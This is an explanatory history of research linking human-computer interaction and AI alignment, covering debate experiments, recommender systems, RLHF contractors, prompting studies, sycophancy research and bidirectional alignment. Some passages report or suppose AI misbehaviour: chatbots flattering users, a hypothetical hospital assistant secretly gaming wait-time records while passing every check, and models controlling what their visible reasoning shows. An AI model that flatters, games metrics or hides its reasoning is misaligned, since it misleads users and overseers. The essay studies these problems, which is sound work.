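These rules helped, but in *Debate update* Barnes and Christiano describe a trick they couldn't stop. Suppose a debater defends an unsafe roster with a 200-step argument. One step is wrong, but neither debater knows which, so the honest debater can't point to the mistake despite knowing that the roster is unsafe. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the mistake, and an honest argument of the same length would look much the same. Barnes and Christiano thought researchers should next study when to trust what a model had learned from its data,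 and that machine learning experiments or theory would suit this better than experiments with people.

Researchers at New York University continued the human experiments. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words, plus an argument for each of two answers. Judges did best when they saw the debaters' chosen quotations but not their arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counterarguments, which made no difference.

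Debate did better when judges had more time and could ask questions. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited participants mainly from the university's debating team. Judges chose between answers to questions about a story they never saw, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. They chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The adviser was meant to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates a system that may only sound truthful. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over the single adviser.

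Later experiments used stronger AI debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debates about COVID-19 raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments and ran similar tests with AI judges.

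| Who judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, after a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people, by weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People started so low because the researchers made sure about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. Debate clearly helped them, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The weighted vote supports Irving and Askell's hunch about groups, though judges who get a third of the answers wrong are still far below OpenAI's 90% target. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance.

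### Forums both sides attended

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss AI's effects with universities and campaign groups. Its first chairs were Eric Horvitz, an HCI pioneer, and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford joined the following year, so the partnership included an AI risk group from early on. Its most useful contribution to this history came later, when it gave researchers access to people who ran large recommender systems.

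The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) began in 2018, and AI risk researchers took part from the start. At the first meeting, Ryan Carey showed that in Russell's framework, a programming error could remove a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. A year later, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared an AI's objective to an employment contract, which can't cover every situation and relies on shared norms to fill the gaps. AIES lasted, and had published 833 papers by July 2025, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. But it mostly connected AI risk research with ethics, while HCI researchers kept sending their main work to CHI.

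Stanford's institute had famous names from both sides. Besides Russell, Adams lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis among its first distinguished fellows. Bengio and Hinton were there as pioneers of neural networks, and their public warnings about losing control of AI came four years later. The institute's partner, the Stanford Center for AI Safety, mainly developed ways to test and verify systems such as aircraft controls and self-driving cars. That is valuable safety work, but it isn't research on machines that resist correction. (The nonprofit Center for AI Safety, known for its 2023 statement on extinction, is a different organisation.)

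In 2021 and 2022, HCI researchers including Michael Muller of IBM also organised workshops on human-centered AI at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference where alignment researchers already presented papers. Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, hosted a seminar on human-centered AI in 2022. Mackay, Shawe-Taylor and van Harmelen (2023), who wrote the seminar's report, came from HCI, machine learning and knowledge representation, and none was known for work on AI risk. The workshops and the seminar connected HCI with AI in general, which was an older and easier connection to make than one with AI risk research.

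### Against the split between near-term and long-term concerns

Meanwhile, a few researchers argued that people had drawn the boundary in the wrong place. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at Cambridge centres on AI's future and on existential risk, published *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They called the division into two camps a mistake because the problems are connected. The rules and institutions people build for today's systems will shape how they handle more powerful ones. If the hospital never learns to audit a simple scheduling tool, it will be poorly prepared to audit an agent.

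In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), a paper for AIES, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected that "near-term" and "long-term" ran together four separate choices:

| Choice | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Present or much more advanced systems? | Today's scheduling tool, or an agent that can run the hospital |
| Immediate or distant effects? | This month's overtime, or whether anyone can still make a roster in 20 years |
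| Well-understood or speculative problems? | Biased appointments, or an assistant that hides its aims |
| Harms of every size, or mainly extreme ones? | A cancelled operation, or the failure of a national health service |

Research on the distant effects of present technology, such as the loss of nurses' skills, is long-term in one sense and near-term in another. HCI fits this description better than it fits either camp, since Shneiderman and Cooley had both worried about slow changes in what people can do.

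Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme could help researchers find colleagues with overlapping interests, but it can't resolve disagreements about which work should take priority. Researchers may agree on where they differ and still compete for the same grant. The arguments also came from people already trying to connect the camps, and focused more on AI ethics and AI risk than on HCI.

### Recommender systems as a shared problem

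Recommender systems, which choose the posts, news and films that people see online, gave the two sides something to work on together. HCI researchers could study the systems' billions of users, and alignment researchers were interested because the systems had an explicit objective that could be wrong.

In 2020 Jonathan Stray, then a fellow of the Partnership on AI and later a member of Russell's centre at Berkeley, warned in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* that a product built to hold attention may end up promoting outrage, and that a scheduling system built for efficiency may disrupt workers' lives with erratic shifts. He and his colleagues then collected cases of companies changing real recommender systems to promote values such as fairness, well-being and accuracy. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes a common method in which people label examples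 according to a value and a model learns to recognise it. RLHF trains its reward model in much the same way.

The largest collaboration produced *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). Its 21 authors included the alignment researcher Hadfield-Menell, HCI researchers such as Amy Zhang, and employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They used value-sensitive design, an HCI approach that starts by identifying the people a system affects and what they consider important. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI rated a draft list of values and then discussed it at a workshop.

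A typical recommender first removes banned material, then narrows what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. It scores each one, largely by how likely the user is to react to it, and may reorder the best to add variety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a news app adds the chance of a click to five times the chance of a share:

| | Chance of click | Chance of share | Engagement score | Quality, as rated by a model |
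|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry rumour about a hospital closure | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.60 | 0.1 |
| Careful report on the same hospital | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.30 | 0.8 |

The rumour wins on engagement. If the company adds quality to the score with weight w, the report wins when w is above about 0.43, because 0.30 + 0.8w is then greater than 0.60 + 0.1w. Alignment researchers can study what happens when a system optimises the new score too hard, but somebody must first decide what quality means, whether the ratings capture it and how much engagement the company will give up.

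Stray and colleagues follow one such decision through a company. A team that wants readers to understand several political views first checks whether showing them opposing articles might backfire. It then asks people to rate sets of articles, trains a model on the ratings, changes the ranking and tests the change on a small group of users. If engagement falls, the team has to negotiate with colleagues. Afterwards it sets limits so later changes don't undo the gain, and it keeps surveying readers, because articles that score well may not make anyone more tolerant.

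The paper also shows why measuring behaviour isn't enough. Older people may read more slowly, so a system that treats reading time as a sign of interest will overestimate how much they like what they see. Controls that do nothing can make users more satisfied. A person with an eating disorder may ask for dieting videos that make the illness worse, so respecting their choice conflicts with protecting their health. Neither a better interface nor a more accurate model of the user's choices would resolve that conflict.

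This collaboration continued after the paper. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Stray about a working group that included people from seven major platforms. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a project by Meta employees, university researchers and campaigners to make volunteers' Facebook feeds respond to their feedback over several months. Recommenders let the two sides study wrong objectives, but not the loss of control that most worried AI risk researchers, because a feed doesn't make plans or try to avoid being switched off.

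### Why these contacts stayed small

The main obstacle seems to have been that the two sides lacked a common object of study. The broadest collaboration was on recommender systems, the one case where both could examine the same working system. In debate research, people had to stand in for machines that didn't exist yet, so HCI researchers had no product to improve and no users to help.

Jobs were scarce too. *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a computational cognitive scientist, estimates that Irving and Askell's appeal led to between zero and two openings a year. The jobs suited people with doctorates who could program and run large experiments. One applicant to DeepMind reported that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research on people. The post's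 author had the right training but thought the work sounded "not fun", because copying an AI experiment with human players teaches a psychologist little about how people think. One person's estimate is weak evidence about the whole job market, but more money alone wouldn't fix the mismatch the post describes. The experiments were designed to answer alignment researchers' questions, while the people best able to run them were often interested in other questions.

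A lasting venue would have helped, though AIES shows that it wasn't enough. Researchers could meet there every year, but their departments still rewarded different work. Irving, who moved to DeepMind and then to Britain's AI Security Institute, kept making the case. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a later paper he co-wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and others, still found the human judgements behind alignment "strikingly under-examined".

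## From 2022: Language models give both fields the same problems

Language models gave both fields a working system to study. To align a model, developers paid people to judge its answers, so the outcome depended on who those people were and what they saw on their screens. People used the finished model by conversing with it, so anyone who could type could find out whether it did what they meant. HCI researchers no longer needed people to simulate a system that didn't exist yet.

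### Who judged InstructGPT's answers

OpenAI worked out the method behind ChatGPT on an earlier model, InstructGPT. InstructGPT started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on web pages, not to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model with RLHF.

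The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The extra training for the full-size InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Training on a small group's judgements had become one of the least compute-intensive ways to improve a language model, so it mattered a good deal who was in the group.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To get the job, they had to do well on a test that partly measured how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually showed each comparison to only one contractor, so it couldn't tell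 which answers people disagreed about.

Each contractor saw a customer's request and between four and nine answers, but not what the customer wanted the answers for. The contractor rated each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, and then ranked the answers. The reward model learned only from the ranking, which was split into pairs, with nine answers making 36 pairs. Suppose a contractor prefers one reply about a drug dose because the other contains a dangerous mistake, and one poem because the other is slightly dull. The reward model would learn only which answer the contractor preferred in each case, because a ranking doesn't include the reason for a preference, its strength or a correction.

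OpenAI's instructions to the contractors also affected how the model answered questions. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model learned to hedge because they had told the contractors to reward humility. They wrote that the model reflected the preferences of the contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, not "human values" in general. They suggested that contractors might edit or criticise answers instead of ranking them, and called designing an interface for this "an interesting human-computer interaction problem".

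In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (February 2026), Shi writes that alignment researchers still often treat that problem as an implementation detail. Shi presents a reference model that divides the design of a feedback screen into five choices, and uses those choices to compare six existing screens. The table shows InstructGPT's screen beside DxHF, a newer design from HCI.

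| Choice | InstructGPT | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs to show | Four to nine answers | Two answers |
| How to present them | As plain text | As two lists of separate claims, with lines joining similar ones |
| What people can explore | Nothing | They can switch between the claims and the full text |
| How people compare | They read everything and rank it | They select a claim, and the screen highlights its counterpart |
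| What the model learns from | The ranking, split into pairs | One choice between the two answers |

A similar screen could help the hospital's nurses compare two draft rosters by showing only the shifts that differ. But DxHF relies on another language model to pick out the claims, and if that model leaves out the dangerous sentence, the person may never see it. Shi's comparison is a classification, not an experiment, so it doesn't show which screen produces a better-behaved model.

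### Specification, process and evaluation alignment

Most users never rank answers for a developer, but all of them have to get the finished model to do what they want. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Interactive AI Alignment*. All five worked at Google, including Martin Wattenberg, a founder of the company's PAIR group, and Meredith Ringel Morris. They observed that people give ordinary software a series of commands, but tell an AI system what result they want and leave the steps to it. The user and the system can then fail to agree at three points. The paper's example is someone who asks a coding assistant to "Write a TODO app".

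| | What the two have to agree on | With the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Specification alignment | What the AI should do, and what it is able to do | It describes the app it intends to write, including which features it will have |
| Process alignment | How the AI should do it | It lists the software libraries and coding style it will use, and the user can change them |
| Evaluation alignment | Whether the result is right, and what it means | It runs the app in a safe test environment and adds comments to the code |

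Terry and colleagues relate the kinds of alignment to two gaps that a user has to cross, which Donald Norman described in 1986. The user of an AI system crosses the first, the "gulf of execution", by specifying the result instead of choosing the actions. Evaluation alignment belongs to the second, the "gulf of evaluation", where the user judges what the system has done. Process alignment involves both gulfs, because a user may want to steer the work and may also need to know how the AI did it to judge the result.

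Suppose the charge nurse asks the hospital's assistant to make next month's roster fairer. "Fairer" could mean equal numbers of night shifts, equal weekends, or a rest for whoever worked last Christmas. For specification alignment, the assistant might propose a limit of five nights per person and the same number of free weekends for everyone. It should add that it can't see leave requests made on paper, so that she knows what it can do.

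For process alignment, the AI could explain that it will swap existing shifts instead of starting again, and the user could tell it not to move two nurses who share childcare. When the roster is ready, a table of each nurse's nights and weekends would let her check it in a minute. Terry and colleagues call this verification, and distinguish it from the harder task of comprehension. She might verify that nobody works more than five nights but not understand that the third week now depends on one nurse staying healthy.

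The nurse and the assistant don't have to agree on everything before work begins. If a mistake is easy to undo, it may be quicker for the assistant to write a draft and the nurse to correct it. If the assistant is about to move operations, she should confirm its interpretation first. This is close to Horvitz's rule for when a system should act, but without the calculations.

Ordinary tests of models leave out some of what the framework covers. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that a model can score well for truthfulness and still fail at evaluation alignment if its users can't verify what it tells them. Terry and colleagues supported their framework with case studies of existing products rather than an experiment of their own. Other researchers had begun to test how well people handle specification and evaluation, and the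 results were not encouraging.

### Can people say what they want?

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched ten people who were not AI experts try to improve a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe. They used BotDesigner, a tool for building chatbots with plain-language instructions, or prompts. The participants tried changes as ideas occurred to them and drew broad conclusions from single cases. They tended to abandon an instruction if it failed once, although the tool let them test it across many conversations. They also expected the chatbot to take instructions as a person would.

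A study of ten people can reveal a difficulty but not how common it is. Later work supports the finding and helps explain it. *Substance Beats Style* examined why students who are new to programming fail to get working code from language models. It compared two explanations, that they lack the technical vocabulary and that they don't realise how much information the model needs. Missing information mattered more than poor wording. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, members of the public who left symptoms out of their medical questions had much the same trouble. A model that asks for the missing detail would probably help such users more than a lesson in writing prompts.

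Prompting still takes skill, even with better models. *How to Ask the AI*, a survey from August 2026, describes it as a systematic skill that can challenge experienced users, partly because a slight rewording may change the answer. Morris goes further and argues in *Communications of the ACM* that prompting is a poor interface and that developers should phase it out as quickly as possible.

Experts have a different problem, which is judging a model's outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied nine professionals who already built products on language models. Their task was to check 100 outputs from a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other things in tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria for a good output and wrote automatic checks for them. Meanwhile, the participants marked outputs good or bad,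 and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their marks.

The participants changed their criteria as they marked outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". People need criteria to judge outputs, but they develop those criteria as they judge. Two participants started by rejecting any output that contained a word that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most of the words were proper nouns. Another couldn't decide whether "Nike" was an acceptable answer when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant marked outputs as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, even though they didn't think the outputs were bad.

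EvalGen didn't solve the problem. The nine participants gave scores from 1 to 7, averaging 3.8, when asked whether its checks matched their marks. Their criteria might have settled with more time, since the session was short and the task unfamiliar. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the participants changed their criteria in response to particular outputs. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover new kinds of mistake.

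Criteria drift is a problem for alignment methods that treat preferences as something people already have. In the basic assistance game, a person's preferences θ are fixed and the machine only has to learn them. Training a reward model likewise uses a contractor's first and hundredth choices as evidence of the same preferences. If people form some of their preferences while looking at the answers, developers need to let them revise earlier judgements, and the order of the answers may affect what the model learns.

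ConstitutionMaker, which Savvas Petridis and colleagues at Google built in 2023, lets people start by reacting to a chatbot's reply instead of writing a criterion. The user says what is good or bad about the reply, or rewrites it, and a language model turns that feedback into a general rule and adds it to the chatbot's instructions. If a nurse complained that a message to a patient was cold, the rule might be to acknowledge the patient's worry before giving the new date. The idea of a "constitution" came from alignment researchers at Anthropic, who had trained a model to follow a written list of principles.

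Petridis and colleagues compared the full tool with a version in which users had to write the rules themselves. The 14 participants found it easier to turn their feedback into rules with the full tool and felt that those rules guided the chatbot better. These results are mainly users' impressions of the tool. A rule based on one cold message may also be wrong for the next patient, who only wants the date, so users would still need to test their rules systematically, which BotDesigner's users avoided doing.

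### When users reward flattery

The research on flattering chatbots that Shneiderman cited in March 2026 shows that things can go wrong even when users are sure of what they like. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants.

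An earlier version, which Cheng and colleagues released in October 2025, describes two of these experiments in detail. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of the chatbots were flattering. Compared with the other participants, people who talked to a flattering chatbot rated themselves, on a seven-point scale, about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

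The effects were roughly two to three times as large in the other experiment, where 804 people read about an invented dispute and imagined being in it. The live experiment is the better guide to ordinary use, but it measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. It also compared two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than talking to nobody. The Decoder reports that neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI reduced the effect.

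Training can turn people's mild preference for flattery into constant flattery by a language model. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two answers 60% of the time. Under the formula that reward models use, the flattering answer will score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A language model trained only to get the highest score would then always flatter users, even though people chose the less flattering answer 40% of the time.

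An alignment researcher would call this goal misspecification, because approval was only a stand-in for good advice. An HCI researcher would see a problem with measuring user satisfaction, since users who enjoy the flattery will report that they are satisfied. Microsoft's guidelines tell designers to learn from users' behaviour and invite their feedback, which would make this fault worse. Neither field can fix it by asking users what they prefer, and neither can ask the person who never gets an apology, because that person isn't in the conversation.

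### From conversations to agents

The three kinds of alignment describe a single exchange, but an agent may work for the same person for months. In October 2026, Long and Chilton, whose flight-booking example showed an agent exceeding its authority, extended the framework to SPEAR, which stands for specification, process, evaluation, adaptation and recalibration. Adaptation concerns what the agent should remember about a user, and recalibration concerns how users adjust their trust and expectations as they learn what the agent can do.

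Suppose a traveller tells the agent that a more distant airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent may keep applying that rule on later trips, when a short journey to the airport matters more. If the traveller accepts each booking out of convenience, the agent will treat this as further evidence for the rule. Long and Chilton propose that the agent ask whether to keep the preference, and let the traveller see and edit everything it has stored.

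The traveller changes too, and may stop reading the full itinerary after several good bookings. Long and Chilton count this as better alignment only if the agent has earned that much trust. The same applies to the charge nurse, who might approve rosters faster every month because the assistant is reliable or because she is tired of checking. Her approval log would look the same in both cases. SPEAR is a position paper with invented examples, so it offers good questions for an experiment but no results.

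OpenAI has brought a similar concern into its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, which is unsurprising given that OpenAI became known for RLHF. Human agency is closer to what Engelbart, Cooley and Shneiderman wanted to protect.

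The two values can conflict. If the nurse tells the assistant to stop asking questions and make every roster itself, a faithful assistant would do so, but after two years nobody on the ward may be able to make one. The list of values isn't enough to settle such a case, and it is evidence of what OpenAI wants from its models, not of how they behave.

### What interaction research has left out

HCI researchers have so far taken more ideas from alignment research than they have contributed to it. They adopted the problem of specification, the idea of a constitution and the word "alignment". Terry and colleagues also suggested that debate, which Irving had proposed for training, could help ordinary users judge an answer, and they thanked Irving and Iason Gabriel for discussions. Alignment researchers gained evidence that the judgements they train models on depend on the screen, the instructions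 and the order of events. Shi's complaint suggests that many of them have yet to act on this evidence.

The most serious omission is that neither framework explains how to handle an AI system that understands its user perfectly but secretly pursues a different goal. Terry and colleagues deliberately left out deceptive AI and systems that exploit flaws in their objectives so they could concentrate on users with a task to finish. SPEAR is mostly about misunderstandings, unclear authority and misplaced trust.

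The hospital's assistant could pass all three of Terry and colleagues' tests while entering patients late in another system, having learned long ago that this shortens the recorded waits. It could correctly state what the nurse means by a fair roster, follow the process she chose and produce a table that she can verify. She would see nothing wrong, because her screen shows the roster and the late entries are in the other system.

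Showing her more of the assistant's reasoning would help only if what she saw was accurate. One system that Terry and colleagues discuss turns a request about a spreadsheet into code, then translates the code into plain steps that the user can edit. A fixed procedure translates the code, so the steps match what will run. When a language model explains its own decision, nothing guarantees that the explanation matches how it made the decision. This is more worrying because the UK AI Security Institute has found that models can increasingly control what their visible reasoning shows.

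Terry and colleagues add that even with a good interface, people may never be able to check everything a much more capable system produces. Irving proposed debate to address this same problem of supervision, which interface design has not solved.

HCI researchers have long planted errors in systems to see whether users notice, and they could still help here by planting a hidden goal. They could build a scheduling assistant that secretly favours one surgeon, then test which displays help nurses catch it. This would show whether people can spot a bias that leaves traces in the schedule, but it would reveal much less about a system that can detect when it is being watched.

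## 2024–2026: Bidirectional alignment reviews and workshops

By 2024 HCI and machine learning researchers were both using the word "alignment", often to mean different things. Hua Shen, then at the University of Michigan, led a team of 24 from universities, Google and Microsoft that tried to fit both fields' work into one framework. Their review, released in June 2024, combines "aligning AI to humans" and "aligning humans to AI" under the name "bidirectional human-AI alignment".

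Most alignment researchers were already trying to align AI to humans. Aligning humans to AI means helping people understand AI, criticise it, work with it and adapt to it. At the hospital, researchers would teach the assistant what the staff consider a fair roster. They would also teach the charge nurse when to distrust its rosters, and find out what happens to the ward once she relies on them.

Shen and colleagues had two reasons for adding the second direction. First, some faults appear only when people use a system. Shen had earlier found that explanations developers thought were effective didn't help people detect an AI's errors. Second, using AI changes people, and therefore what they want from it. Another team had found that an AI writing assistant changed how people wrote and how they saw their writing, which created new requirements for the next assistant.

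### How the team chose its papers

The team started with 34,213 papers, mostly from January 2019 to January 2024. They came mainly from leading conferences on HCI, machine learning and natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. A search of titles and abstracts for words such as "human", "alignment", "trust" and "feedback" left 2,136. The team then kept the 411 papers that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how developers had built human values into AI.

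Thirteen researchers labelled the papers by subject. Shen covered all 411 and the other twelve divided them up, so each paper had two readers. Once the framework was ready, two people independently recorded which parts of it each paper dealt with, and they agreed 78% of the time. That figure includes agreement by chance. Two people who each assigned a topic to a random 10% of papers would still agree on about 82% of all the papers (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). The review is therefore a better guide to which subjects researchers studied than to exactly how many papers dealt with each.

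The team also left out speech, games, wearable devices, mobile phones and accessibility, which are large subjects in HCI. Its picture of the field is mainly of people typing to language models.

### Two directions and four questions

Shen and colleagues divided each direction into two questions.

| Direction | Question | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AI to humans | 1. Which values matter, and how do people specify them? | The nurse rewrites a cold message to a patient, and the assistant learns from her changes |
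| AI to humans | 2. How can developers build those values into AI? | Each ward gets rosters that fit its own idea of fairness |
| Humans to AI | 3. How do people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI? | The nurse discovers that the assistant is reliable except around public holidays |
| Humans to AI | 4. How do people and society change their behaviour? | After two years, the staff make better rosters, or can no longer make one |

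The papers they cite show how much the framework covers. For the first question, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) used people's edits to improve AI-written summaries. For the second, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) adapted language models to the preferences of particular groups, using only a few examples from each.

On the third question, Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) studied when clinicians ignore, trust or negotiate with an AI's treatment recommendations. On the fourth, Shin and colleagues (2023) found that superhuman AI had improved the decisions of human Go players, partly by leading them to try new moves. One of Shin's co-authors was Tom Griffiths, an original partner in Russell's centre at Berkeley.

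Some parts of the framework had far more research behind them than others. Developers evaluated models with automatic tests much more often than with people. HCI researchers had put a lot of work into explaining particular AI decisions, but less into teaching people the general skills they need to use and question AI. Few papers looked at AI's wider effects on society.

Most studies of people working with AI also assumed that the AI was the less capable partner. Shen and colleagues warned in 2024 that this might stop being true, and on many coding tasks it has. Much of the research they reviewed therefore describes a division of labour that some users no longer use.

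### How HCI and machine learning papers differed

Shen and colleagues compared how people in the two kinds of study told an AI system what they wanted.

| | Machine learning and NLP | HCI |
|---|---|---|
| What people provide | Mostly ratings, rankings and written language | A wider range, including sketches and location |
| When they provide it | Mostly while developers train the model | Mostly while they use the finished system |
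| What researchers do with it | Use it as training data | Study it to understand how people behave |

Suppose a nurse using an AI scheduling assistant moves a shift from Tuesday to Thursday. A machine learning researcher might record that she prefers Thursday and train the assistant on thousands of such choices, even though this one could be a mistake. An HCI researcher might ask why she moved it, learn that she had misread the screen, and improve the screen without changing how the assistant ranks rosters.

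The review also examined which human values researchers had studied. The team started with a list that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz had developed to apply across many cultures, then added values that people look for in AI tools. Of the resulting 69 values, the team marked at least 26 as missing from all 411 papers. These include loyalty, family security, a sense of belonging and protecting the environment. These findings combine all the papers, so they don't show whether HCI and machine learning researchers neglected different values.

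Some of the gaps may come from labelling. "Health" is among the missing values, yet the review elsewhere cites a paper on mental health. The headings are also debatable, since the team placed transparency and autonomy under "human-likeness", although Shneiderman had spent decades arguing that machines should be transparent and should *not* resemble people.

A developer with a complete list of values would still not know what to do when those values conflict. Schwartz held that people rank their values and trade them off. Shen and colleagues note that training on people's combined preferences can favour the majority. If most nurses on a ward have no children, an assistant trained on all the nurses' preferences may learn to ignore school holidays.

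### The 2025 position paper

The team had submitted its review to the ACM. The following year, it took the argument to machine learning researchers at NeurIPS, where *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) urged the research community to define "alignment" explicitly and to include the changing relationship between people and AI in the definition.

Twenty-one of the 24 original authors signed this version. They changed "aligning humans *to* AI" to "aligning humans *with* AI". They also named three large gaps in the research: the design of long-term interaction, the modelling of human values, and mutual understanding between people and AI.

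The evidence was still a set of more than 400 papers. By the time of the conference, the newest were nearly two years old, and companies had begun selling agents that could work for hours without supervision. The case for studying long-term interaction had grown stronger, but the review contained little evidence about how people were getting on with such agents.

### From Singapore to Barcelona

Shen and her colleagues also organised a series of events, starting with a workshop in Singapore in April 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. ICLR's *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a programme centred on machine learning techniques for systems that keep adapting to people, and on ways to evaluate them and their effects on different populations. The same conference hosted a separate workshop on "human-AI coevolution" (ICLR, 2025), so interest in the subject went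 beyond one team.

Days later the group held a discussion session at CHI. In its abstract, *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) called existing alignment research AI-centred, static and one-way. At the end of the year they taught a NeurIPS tutorial that covered the different roles people can play in alignment, then the framework, human values and ways of measuring them. A CHI workshop in Barcelona followed in April 2026.

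Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) give the best account of the response in their proposal for that workshop, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*. They report that the ICLR workshop received more than 100 submissions, over 100 people filled the room at CHI, and more than 250 joined an online discussion channel. The organisers thought HCI had been "notably absent" from the alignment workshops at machine learning conferences in 2024.

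These figures are good evidence of interest, but the proposal doesn't describe any finding or joint project from the 2025 events. The most visible results of those events so far are a community, a shared reading list and further meetings. The Barcelona plan was more ambitious. In three hours, including breaks, groups would map the problems, suggest solutions and outline short papers they could finish together afterwards.

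The organisers did avoid a weakness of earlier attempts such as the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which researchers had to travel to even though it was a new venue that their departments might not value. They presented much the same framework at several conferences that HCI and machine learning researchers already attended.

### BiCA, an attempt to build a system that adapts both ways

Most of this work was conceptual. In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (September 2025) tried to turn the idea into a training method called Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA). Its main test is a navigation game on an 8×8 grid with obstacles. The AI moves but sees only a 3×3 patch, while its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a compass direction or a number.

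The pair earns 50 points for reaching the goal. It loses 1 point for each step, 5 for each collision and 0.05 for each symbol the players send, and has at most 80 steps. If it arrives after 20 steps with one collision and 40 symbols, it scores 50 − 20 − 5 − 2 = 23. Short, clear messages lead to higher scores, which gives the two players a reason to develop a code.

In the comparison system only the AI learned, as in RLHF, while its partner's behaviour stayed fixed. With BiCA both learned, within limits. Each player had a budget for how far its behaviour could move from where it started, and training penalised anything beyond it:

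penalty = λ × max(0, D − τ)

Here τ is the budget, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose a nurse at first accepts half of the assistant's suggestions, and the budget is 0.1.

| Share she accepts later | D | Over budget? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02 | No |
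| 90% | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37 | Yes |

The budget limits how much she changes, regardless of the direction or the reason, so it would penalise her equally for learning to trust a good assistant and for becoming careless about a bad one.

BiCA reached the goal in 85.5% of games, compared with 70.3% for the one-way system, and averaged 53.8 steps instead of 59.7. Li and Song also report that it was 23% more robust in unfamiliar conditions. They describe this as an improvement in safety, by which they mean reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and having well-founded confidence. The experiment didn't test whether a system might pursue a goal of its own.

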